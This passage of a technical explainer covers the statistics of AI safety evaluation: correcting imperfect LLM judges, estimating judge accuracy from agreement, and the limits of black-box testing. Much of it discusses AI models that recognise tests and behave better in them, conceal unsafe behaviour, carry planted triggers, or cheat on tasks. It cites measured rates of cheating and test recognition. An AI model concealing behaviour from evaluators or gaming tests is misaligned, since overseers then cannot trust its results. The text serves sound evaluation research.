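All 56 of these models come from one base model, and all five in Treutlein and colleagues' audit come from one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anything about a base model that makes flaws easy to find raises the success rate on every model built from it. If the results for any two of the 56 models had a correlation of 0.1, the Kish formula would give an effective number of 56 / (1 + 55 × 0.1), or about 8.6. The standard error of a detection rate near 50% would then be 17 percentage points instead of 7.

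The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and measuring it would require data from more than one base model. Running the investigator 16 times on each model doesn't help, because it averages out the randomness in the investigation but adds no models. To estimate rates that apply to a new model, researchers would need several unrelated bases. They could check the rates by predicting the results for each base from the others. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions built on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, which allow a first comparison of this kind.

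### Correcting a judge with human labels

People can label responses far more easily than they can label models. Comparing their labels with an AI judge's verdicts gives the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate, and the evaluator can then correct the share of responses that the judge flags:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives from the equation for the judge's average score. The same correction applies to a judge that marks answers as right. The judge in Lee and colleagues' example accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a score of 60% corrects to (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is zero for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. When J is small,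 the correction magnifies errors. With J = 0.2, an error of 2 points in the flagged rate becomes 10 points in the corrected rate.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this correction to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. People label a small random sample of responses, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger one. If the judge has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, a model exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of

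α′ = f + (d − f) × α

The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share than α′ minus a safety margin. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit, the margin is

1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/n₀]

Here n is the size of the large sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labelled sample. The first term accounts for sampling error in the large sample, and the other two account for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates.

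Suppose the limit on the true failure rate is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. The judge labels 10,000 responses, and people label 100, of which 20 are harmful. At the limit, the judge would flag 30% of responses. The margin is 5 points, so the model passes only if the judge flags less than 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.7%. If the evaluator knew the judge's rates exactly, the model could pass with a true failure rate of 24.1%. About 98% of the variance behind the margin comes from the 100 human labels, so having the judge label more responses would hardly help.

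Feng, Shen and colleagues prove that the probability of passing a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit is at most the chosen 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square roots of the three sample sizes. This term matters when failures are rare. A random sample of 100 responses from a model that fails 0.1% of the time will usually contain no failures, and without any, the judge's detection rate can't be estimated.

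They also derive when the judge is worth using. If r is the true failure rate and the samples are large, the method passes acceptable models more often than a test based on the human labels alone if and only if

(d − f)² > [α² × d(1 − d)/r + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − r)] / [r(1 − r)]

With a limit of 25% and a true rate of 20%, the judge in the example just qualifies, since 0.64 exceeds 0.57. A judge with test A's rates of 80% and 10% does not qualify, since 0.49 is less than 0.71. An evaluator with such a judge would do better to use only the 100 human labels.

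This loss doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, by which extra evidence can't hurt, because the method uses the human labels only to measure the judge. *Prediction-powered inference*, a rival approach, starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's flagged rates in the two samples. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, Feng, Shen and colleagues found that their method clearly beat human labels alone when the judge was reliable. Prediction-powered methods usually did better than this method, especially with poor judges. No practical method matched the results possible with known error rates.

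### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Reusing one set of error rates for several models saves labelling, but it assumes that a judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, not on which model wrote it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with two judges and two models on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives each judge's J on each model's answers.

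| Subject | Judge | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at assessing one model's answers than the other's. Using the same error rates for both models reversed one comparison, and the confidence interval favoured the wrong model.

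For example, suppose Lee and colleagues' judge accepts 90% of two models' correct answers, but it accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 50% of the second's, because the second writes more persuasively. If the first model is right 60% of the time and the second 50%, the judge accepts 66% of the first model's answers and 70% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first model's error rates gives 60% and 67%, so the weaker model appears better.

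*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a similar fault in a safety test that measures how often AI agents commit simulated murder. An earlier grader, based on GPT-4.1, flagged about twice as many murders as it should have, and the excess differed between the groups of models being compared. Results also drifted between sessions. An apparent gap of 8.3 points between two groups shrank to 0.2 when the researchers measured both in the same session.

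The method in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) includes a check for such differences. It treats a judge's score as a *surrogate*, a cheap measurement that stands in for an expensive one. The evaluator uses a small sample with expensive labels to fit a curve that predicts the label from the score and never falls as the score rises. For each new model or prompt, the evaluator collects a few more expensive labels and tests whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator must recalibrate or decline to report a value.

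They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, with five model configurations. With expensive labels for 5% of the responses, the method ranked pairs of configurations correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. The 95% confidence intervals computed from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while the calibrated ones contained it about 95% of the time. The check also flagged a deliberately unhelpful configuration, whose quality the curve overstated by 0.31 on average. However, the expensive labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can predict a stronger judge's labels, and any bias in GPT-5 would carry over.

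The curve gives a posterior probability of harm, which depends on how common harmful responses were in the calibration sample. To get a likelihood ratio, the evaluator divides the posterior odds by the odds in that sample. If 20% of the sample was harmful and a score of 7 implies a 60% chance of harm, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:2, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 6.

When labels are scarce, an evaluator might pool data from several judges into one average table, which discards the identity of the judge. If a flag is equally likely to come from a test with A's rates or one with C's, the pooled rates are 75% and 20%, and every flag has a ratio of 3.75 instead of 8 or 2.3. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* that extra signals can make up for this loss if there are two states and two results and no source is misleading. Many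 extra signals are needed only when the average source is close to uninformative.

A judge's error rates on responses aren't enough to give a test's error rates on models. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported steps form a well-supported chain only if the systems, populations and conditions match where the steps join. In the fifty-prompt version of test A, unsafe models answer harmfully 13% of the time and safe ones 5%, so each harmful answer has a likelihood ratio of 2.6. A judge that flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones would flag 20.4% of the unsafe models' answers and 14% of the safe ones', which lowers the ratio for a flagged answer to 1.5. That figure is right only if the judge has the same error rates on safe and unsafe models.

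### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With at least three tests, an evaluator can estimate error rates without any labels. The simplest case has equal numbers of safe and unsafe models, and tests that are equally accurate in both states. Write the state s as +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, and a test's result x as +1 for a flag and −1 for no flag. The product x × s is +1 when the test is right and −1 when it is wrong, so for a test with accuracy p its average is

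a = 2p − 1

Since s² = 1, the product of two results x₁x₂ equals (x₁s)(x₂s). If the tests are conditionally independent, whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is, so the average of x₁x₂ is a₁a₂. Call this average the moment m₁₂. It equals the share of models on which the two tests agree minus the share on which they disagree, so the evaluator can measure it without knowing any model's state. Three tests give three moments, and

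m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃ = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃) = a₁²

Three tests with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 65% have values of a of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so the moments are 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. An evaluator who sees only the moments computes 0.24 × 0.18 / 0.12 = 0.36, takes the square root to get 0.6, and recovers the accuracy of 80%. The root could also be −0.6, which would mean an accuracy of 20%. The evaluator can't rule this out from the data, because swapping the labels "safe" and "unsafe" leaves every agreement unchanged, and so has to assume that the tests are mostly better than guessing.

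Shared errors break the identity. Suppose the tests with accuracies of 80% and 70% are both wrong on 10% of models, instead of the 6% expected under independence. Their moment rises from 0.24 to 0.40, and the estimates change:

| Test | True accuracy | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 89% |
| 2 | 70% | 76% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |

The two tests that share errors appear more accurate than they are, and the independent test appears less accurate than it is. Combining the results then makes the mistake larger. The estimated accuracies imply a joint likelihood ratio of 25 when tests 1 and 2 both flag a model, but the true ratio is 6, because 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones are flagged by both tests.

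With three tests, nothing in the moments reveals the problem, since any three suitable numbers fit some set of accuracies. A fourth test provides a check, because independence requires

m₁₂ × m₃₄ = m₁₃ × m₂₄ = m₁₄ × m₂₃

If the fourth test has an accuracy of 75%, all three products should be 0.036. With the shared errors, the first is 0.060. But the check can't detect an error common to every test. For the judges in the earlier example who all read one transcript, agreement gives an estimate of 90%, which is their accuracy in judging the transcript. Their accuracy in judging the model is 78% when there are equal numbers of safe and unsafe models.

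The Dawid–Skene method, which the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, drops the assumptions of equal numbers and equal accuracy. It alternates between estimating the models' states from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those states. Three tests with two possible results each have six error rates, and the share of unsafe models is a seventh unknown. The tests' eight joint outcomes provide seven independent frequencies, just enough to determine the seven unknowns.

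Estimating error rates from agreement between tests works better for responses than for whole models because it requires many cases. With 56 models, a moment of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.13.

### Modelling what the judges share

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds the shared cause to the hidden state, which then consists of a response's true quality and one or more *confounders*, such as its length, that affect many judges at once. One version, CARE-SVD, inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits the result into a sparse part, which describes direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, which describes the hidden factors. Another version, CARE-Tensor, uses the sparse part to sort the judges into three groups that are approximately independent given the hidden state. It then applies a more general form of the three-test identity with four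 states (high or low quality, with or without the confounder).

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on 12 datasets, using 11 to 20 small language models as judges. The table shows accuracy on four of the datasets.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Choosing the safer of two answers | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
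| Choosing the better of two answers | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Choosing the better summary | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid–Skene did much worse than a majority vote on two of the four tasks, as one would expect if it treated shared errors as evidence of accuracy. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all four. It also resisted some attacks on judges. When the answer under review was only the phrase "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted it as correct 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. But against four of the six attacks, CARE-Tensor accepted 37% to 50% of the empty answers.

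Without labels to show which hidden factor is quality, CARE-SVD assumes it is the one that accounts for most of what the judges share. If all the judges' scores depended more on length than on quality, CARE-SVD would mistake length for quality and report the judges as accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when this is a risk. Such a set would also help in choosing between the two versions of CARE, whose accuracies differ by 12 points on the summaries.

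### From an approximate table to a decision

Errors in a table carry over into every likelihood ratio computed from it. Suppose an evaluator calibrates test A on 50 unsafe and 50 safe models, and the test flags 40 of the unsafe models and 5 of the safe ones. The estimated likelihood ratio for a flag is 8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.4 to 19. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms, so testing more safe models would narrow the interval more than testing more unsafe ones. If the evaluator calibrates B and C in the same way on separate models, the combined ratio of 224 for three flags has an interval of very roughly 47 to 1,070. If one model in ten is unsafe, a model flagged by all three tests then has a posterior probability of being unsafe between 84% and 99%.

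Chance errors in separate calibrations partly cancel, but a shared bias compounds. If every false-alarm rate is 1.5 times its estimate, the evidence is overstated by a factor of 3.4 after three flags and 58 after ten. Calibrating all the tests on one family of models makes a shared bias more likely.

To find what such errors can cost in a decision, one can use a measure that the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced in 1964. The *deficiency* of test P relative to test Q is the error that remains when someone imitates Q as well as possible by adding noise to P:

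δ(P, Q) = min over M of max over states of ½ Σ_y |Σₓ M(y | x) × P(x | state) − Q(y | state)|

δ is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P. Test A can imitate B's flag rates to within 2.2 percentage points in both states, and B can imitate A's to within 12.6. If losses in a decision vary by at most L, any expected loss attainable with Q is attainable with P to within δ × L, because imitating Q with P changes the probability of any set of results by at most δ.

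A similar argument applies when a test's probability table is estimated. Let ε be the largest difference, in any state, between the true and estimated probabilities of any set of results. This difference is at least as large as the deficiency in either direction, because one way to imitate the other version of the test is to leave the signal unchanged. For any rule, the expected loss computed from the estimated table is within ε × L of the true one. The rule that looks best under the estimated table can therefore have a true expected loss at most 2 × ε × L above that of the best rule, since the estimate can be off by ε × L for each of the two rules.

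For conditionally independent tests, ε is at most the sum of the errors for the separate tests. If every rate for A, B and C is accurate to within 1 point, ε is at most 0.03. In the release decision where releasing an unsafe model loses 10 units, weighting this bound by the prior limits the extra loss to 114 units per 1,000 models, added to the 211 units lost with exact tables. With errors of 5 points, the limit on the extra loss rises to 570 units, so the total could reach 781, compared with 900 with no tests.

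The actual loss is often much smaller, because an error matters only if it changes the action. With exact tables, the best rule in this decision is to withhold any model that A or B flags. If A's false-alarm rate is really 15% instead of 10%, the expected loss is 253 units, but that rule is still best, so the error in the table does not add to the loss.

The bound is little help when the stakes are very high. If releasing an unsafe model means a loss of 1,000 units, the bound allows an extra loss of about 6 units per model when each rate is off by 1 point. Withholding every model would lose only 0.9 units per model, so a table of that accuracy can't guarantee that acting on the tests is better than releasing nothing.

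## What if the model behaves differently when tested?

A long series of passed tests is strong evidence of safety if an unsafe model would misbehave at random, but no evidence if it would always behave well in tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) works through both possibilities with a simple *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

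### A thousand passed tests

A company has built an AI coding assistant and worries that it may deliberately write insecure code. The company will run 1,000 tests and release the assistant only if it passes them all, after which people will use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always writes secure code. An unsafe one writes insecure code 1% of the time, independently on each task, so the probability that it passes every test is

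0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0043%

Passing them all therefore lowers the odds that the model is unsafe from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

This calculation multiplies 1,000 likelihood ratios, which is correct only if the tests are independent given that the model is unsafe. Kovařík and colleagues present it to criticise it. It assumes that the 1% rate is fixed and known in advance, but a capable model with aims of its own might misbehave only when it expects not to be caught. They compare such a model to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and temporarily lowered emissions. Like the cars, the model doesn't need intentions for the argument to hold. It only has to act as if it were reasoning strategically.

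In the worst case, an unsafe model can always tell a test from real use. It then passes every test, just as a safe model does, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay even.

Tests that the model can't tell from real use are better, but still provide much less evidence than the simple calculation suggests. An unsafe model must now misbehave at the same rate p in both settings. Suppose it gains 1 unit from each insecure answer in real use, and nothing from secure answers or from being held back. Its expected gain is

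(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p × 10,000

This is largest when p is 1/1001. At that rate, the model has a 37% chance of passing all the tests and would write about ten insecure answers if released. Passing all the tests is then only 2.7 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, which leaves a 27% probability that the model is unsafe.

With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the model's best rate of insecure answers falls to about 1 in 10,000. An unsafe model using that rate still passes every test 37% of the time, so a pass gives the company no stronger evidence of safety, but the expected number of insecure answers drops from ten to one.

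Kovařík and colleagues add two complications. If real use sometimes contains signs that could never appear in a test, an unsafe model may do best by misbehaving only when it sees them, and then no number of tests will expose it. The evaluator may also fail to recognise some harmful answers and record them as passes. They present all of these theoretical models as illustrations and warn against treating the results as facts about real systems.

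### A ceiling of five to one

Some unsafe models may conceal their behaviour when tested. Suppose the tests never flag a safe model, and that 20% of unsafe models conceal their behaviour and always pass. Each test independently flags the other 80%, called *open*, half the time. An unsafe model then passes a single test with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

Multiplying this average over ten passes gives a likelihood ratio of (1/0.6)¹⁰, or 165 to 1 in favour of safety. But the probability that an unsafe model passes all ten tests is

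0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ = 20.1%

so the correct ratio is 5 to 1.

| Tests passed | Ratio for safety if multiplied | Correct ratio | Share of remaining unsafe models that conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 13 | 4.4 | 89% |
| 10 | 165 | 4.98 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 27,000 | 5.00 | over 99.99% |

Passing tests can never produce a likelihood ratio above 5 to 1 in favor of safety, because a fifth of unsafe models conceal their behavior and pass every test. If one model in ten is unsafe, a model that passes ten tests still has a 2.2% probability of being unsafe, while multiplying the average pass rates would give 0.07%. An evaluator who should release a model only if this probability is below 1% would wrongly release it based on the lower figure.

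As with other hidden traits, the product rule holds again once the state includes whether the model conceals unsafe behavior during tests. The three states are safe, open (unsafe but not concealing it) and concealing, and the probabilities of a pass are 1, 1/2 and 1. The canonical signal of a pass is therefore (40%, 20%, 40%), and multiplying ten of these and normalizing gives (49.98%, 0.05%, 49.98%). The passes have almost ruled out an open model, but they don't favor a safe model over a concealing one because both always pass. With priors of 90%, 8% and 2%, the posteriors are 97.8%, 0.01% and 2.2%.

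A better test of open models can't raise the ratio in favour of safety above 5 to 1. If the test caught every open model, one pass would reach that limit and further passes would add nothing. To exceed it, the evaluator needs a test that gives different results for concealing and safe models. Suppose a reading of the model's internal activity flags half of all concealing models and no safe ones. A clean reading after the ten passes then raises the ratio to about 10 to 1. A second clean reading raises it to about 20 to 1 if the readings are independent given which of the three states the model is in, but adds nothing if both would miss the same concealing models.

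The ceiling is one divided by the share of unsafe models that always pass, and evaluators can't learn that share from passed tests. An evaluator who is unsure of the share must use its average. If an evaluator is 90% confident that the share is 1% but allows a 10% chance that it is 50%, the average is 5.9%. The ceiling is then about 17 to 1, even though the most likely share would give 100 to 1.

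### What black-box tests can't establish

A *black-box* test uses only a model's outputs. Three papers from 2026 derive limits on such tests under different assumptions.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that is dangerous only on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of real ones. On all other inputs, the dangerous model gives exactly the same outputs as a safe one. L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and the rest. If an evaluator draws m test inputs at random and uses the outputs to estimate the model's average loss in real use, then for at least one of the two models the expected error is at least

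(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose triggers make up 20% of real inputs and 0.1% of test inputs, and the dangerous model causes harm on every trigger and nowhere else. Its true rate of harm is 20%, and the safe model's is zero. After 100 tests, the expected error is at least 4.5 percentage points. After 3,000 tests, the bound falls to 0.25 points, because the tests have probably included a trigger by then. If triggers never appear in tests, the bound stays at 5 points no matter how many tests the evaluator runs. In that case the actual error is larger than the bound, because the best available estimate is 10%, which is off by 10 points for either model.

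This result does not require the model to conceal anything. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then used in a snowy region.

Evaluators can also choose each input based on earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random, because every new input has the same chance ε of being one. The bound then becomes (ε × L / 4) × (1 − m × ε). This bound is a much weaker warning, because such triggers are as rare in real use as in tests, so they rarely cause harm.

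A further theorem covers triggers that are common in real use but practically impossible to find in tests. It relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and applies only if someone who controls the real inputs has a secret key that the evaluator lacks. The theorem therefore describes a back door that someone has planted, and is not evidence that ordinary training produces such models.

Srivastava proposes getting around these limits with a probe that detects, from the model's internal state, whether it is responding to a trigger. As with an imperfect judge, the evaluator can use the probe's error rates to correct the share of inputs it flags. But this requires a sample of real inputs, which evaluators may not have before release. The paper also gives a sample size for estimating the total risk, but the proof contains an error. The correction for the average loss on triggers can also be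 badly biased. For example, if triggers make up 10% of inputs, the probe is right 90% of the time, and the true loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, the corrected estimate averages 0.56 instead of 1.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, asks how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use if it has only imperfect clues about which it is in. Let I be the mutual information between everything the model sees and its setting, measured with natural logarithms. If losses range from 0 to B, the difference between the model's average losses in the two settings is at most

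B × √(2 × I)

The proof requires each action to have the same loss in both settings, and the formula as given holds when the settings are equally likely.

For example, suppose the model's only clue is a signal that is right 75% of the time in both settings. Then I is 0.13, and the bound allows average losses to differ by 51% of B. A model that misbehaved exactly when the signal pointed to real use could come close to this limit, since it would misbehave 25% of the time in tests and 75% outside them. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 1% of B would require I to be below 0.00005, so even faint clues can matter. The bound covers the worst case, and a model that ignores the clues behaves the same way in both settings.

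Santos-Grueiro also tried to train models not to represent the setting internally. The experiments used small Qwen and Llama models with planted faults, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. The training could suppress the faults without reducing performance on the chosen measure of usefulness. But when the Qwen model was trained out of agreeing with a flat-earther, a probe of its final layer stopped identifying the setting long before the fault disappeared. The insecure code fault disappeared while a probe could still identify the setting. A probe's failure to identify the setting is therefore weak evidence that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it.

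Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives a limit on behavioural testing based on which inputs an evaluator can tell apart. If a model can tell apart all the inputs that its evaluator can, some way of answering passes every test the evaluator can grade. The model could also answer exactly as a less capable model would, and no behavioural test could then distinguish the two. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but they can show that it lacks one only if the evaluator assumes the model is cooperating.

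The theory assumes that a model keeps no memory between questions. It proves that a suitable way of answering exists, but not that a real model could find it. The result therefore limits what evaluators can rule out, and it does not predict that models will hide abilities.

Mahran gives a condition close to the one in the three-state example: another monitor adds information only if it separates two situations that all the existing monitors confuse. Further behavioural tests that concealing models always pass don't separate those models from safe ones, but a reading of internal activity may. If an evaluator compares several sources, such as answers, written reasoning and system logs, a model that controls one source and can't influence the others can hide only what the others all miss.

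### How often do models recognise tests?

The ceiling depends on how many unsafe models conceal their behaviour. Nobody has measured that, although researchers have measured how well models recognise tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They report the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest.

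The measured ability depends partly on the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more realistic, and the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers also note that asking the models directly should give an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided they answer honestly.

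*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had also begun to recognize tests, going from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the finding came from Neo Research, whose tests included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

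Figures from November 2026 are closer to what an evaluator needs. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that its models were treating an audit as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the company's system card, a report published with a new model.

| Model | Audit transcripts in which test recognition shaped a choice |
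|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These percentages don't measure how often the model conceals something, because the choice might be harmless and the AI judge that produced the scores makes errors. cheema objects that the system card hardly estimates whether recognition makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Recognition changes the likelihood ratio only through this effect on behaviour. If a model recognises every test but behaves exactly as it would in real use, its test results are as informative as those of a model that recognises none.

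*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. The experiment gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

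The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a difference this large would greatly weaken the evidence from runs without cheating. Ten independent runs without cheating are 64 times as likely to come from a model that never cheats as from one that cheats 34% of the time. If the second model's rate falls to 7% because it recognises the test, they are only twice as likely.

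Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. The benchmark alone can't show how much of this improvement would carry over to real use.

Other studies found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These results may not apply to newer models, since the two versions of Fable responded so differently to the same sentence. Recognising a test can also distort measurements of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the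 model recognised a web-search benchmark and acted on this, making its score less trustworthy.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model said it was being tested too often for the results to be worth interpreting. The paper also found that every model studied distinguished tests from real use in at least some of its internal layers, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

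### Imperfect concealment

The ceiling of 5 to 1 holds only if concealing models never fail a test. If each one has a 1% chance of failing any test, independently of the others, 299 passes favour safety by 100 to 1. If the chance is 0.1%, reaching the same ratio takes 2,995 passes. These are also the numbers of trials without a failure needed for 95% upper confidence limits of 1% and 0.1% on the failure rate. If only some concealing models never fail, the ratio still has a ceiling, which is 10 to 1 when they make up half of the concealing models.

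A slip may also be hard to interpret. Mahran points out that an inexact imitation of a weaker model shows only that the two models differ. To conclude that one is hiding something, the evaluator needs to know what mistakes an honest weak model would make. A detector that treated every failure as a sign of hidden ability would flag honest weak models and miss a perfect imitator.

Evaluators can also test for concealment directly by changing only the clues about the setting and comparing the model's behaviour. A difference as large as Fable 5.2's, 34% against 7%, would usually show up with about 35 runs of each version. Unchanged behaviour favours a safe model over a concealing one only if the concealing model would have mistaken the version without the added line for real use, because a concealing model that recognised both versions as tests would behave well in both.

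Access to a model's internals avoids some of this difficulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activations, they made it behave in the test as it did with real users. If such an adjustment exposed three quarters of the concealing models in the earlier example, the ceiling would rise from 5:1 to 20:1. However, Hua and colleagues trained the behaviour in deliberately, and the method may work less well on behaviour that arises during ordinary training.

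Kovařík and colleagues similarly argue that a capable model might come to behave in ways that make interpretability methods in general less informative, although they think this may be harder than passing a standard benchmark.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models have no severe hidden misalignment, based on behavioural tests, experience with earlier models, how the current models were trained, and experiments with training designed to produce misalignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The evidence beyond behavioural tests increases how much the combined evidence can show to the extent that it would look different if a model were concealing misalignment. Experience with earlier models, for example, helps in this way only if the company would have noticed concealment in those models.
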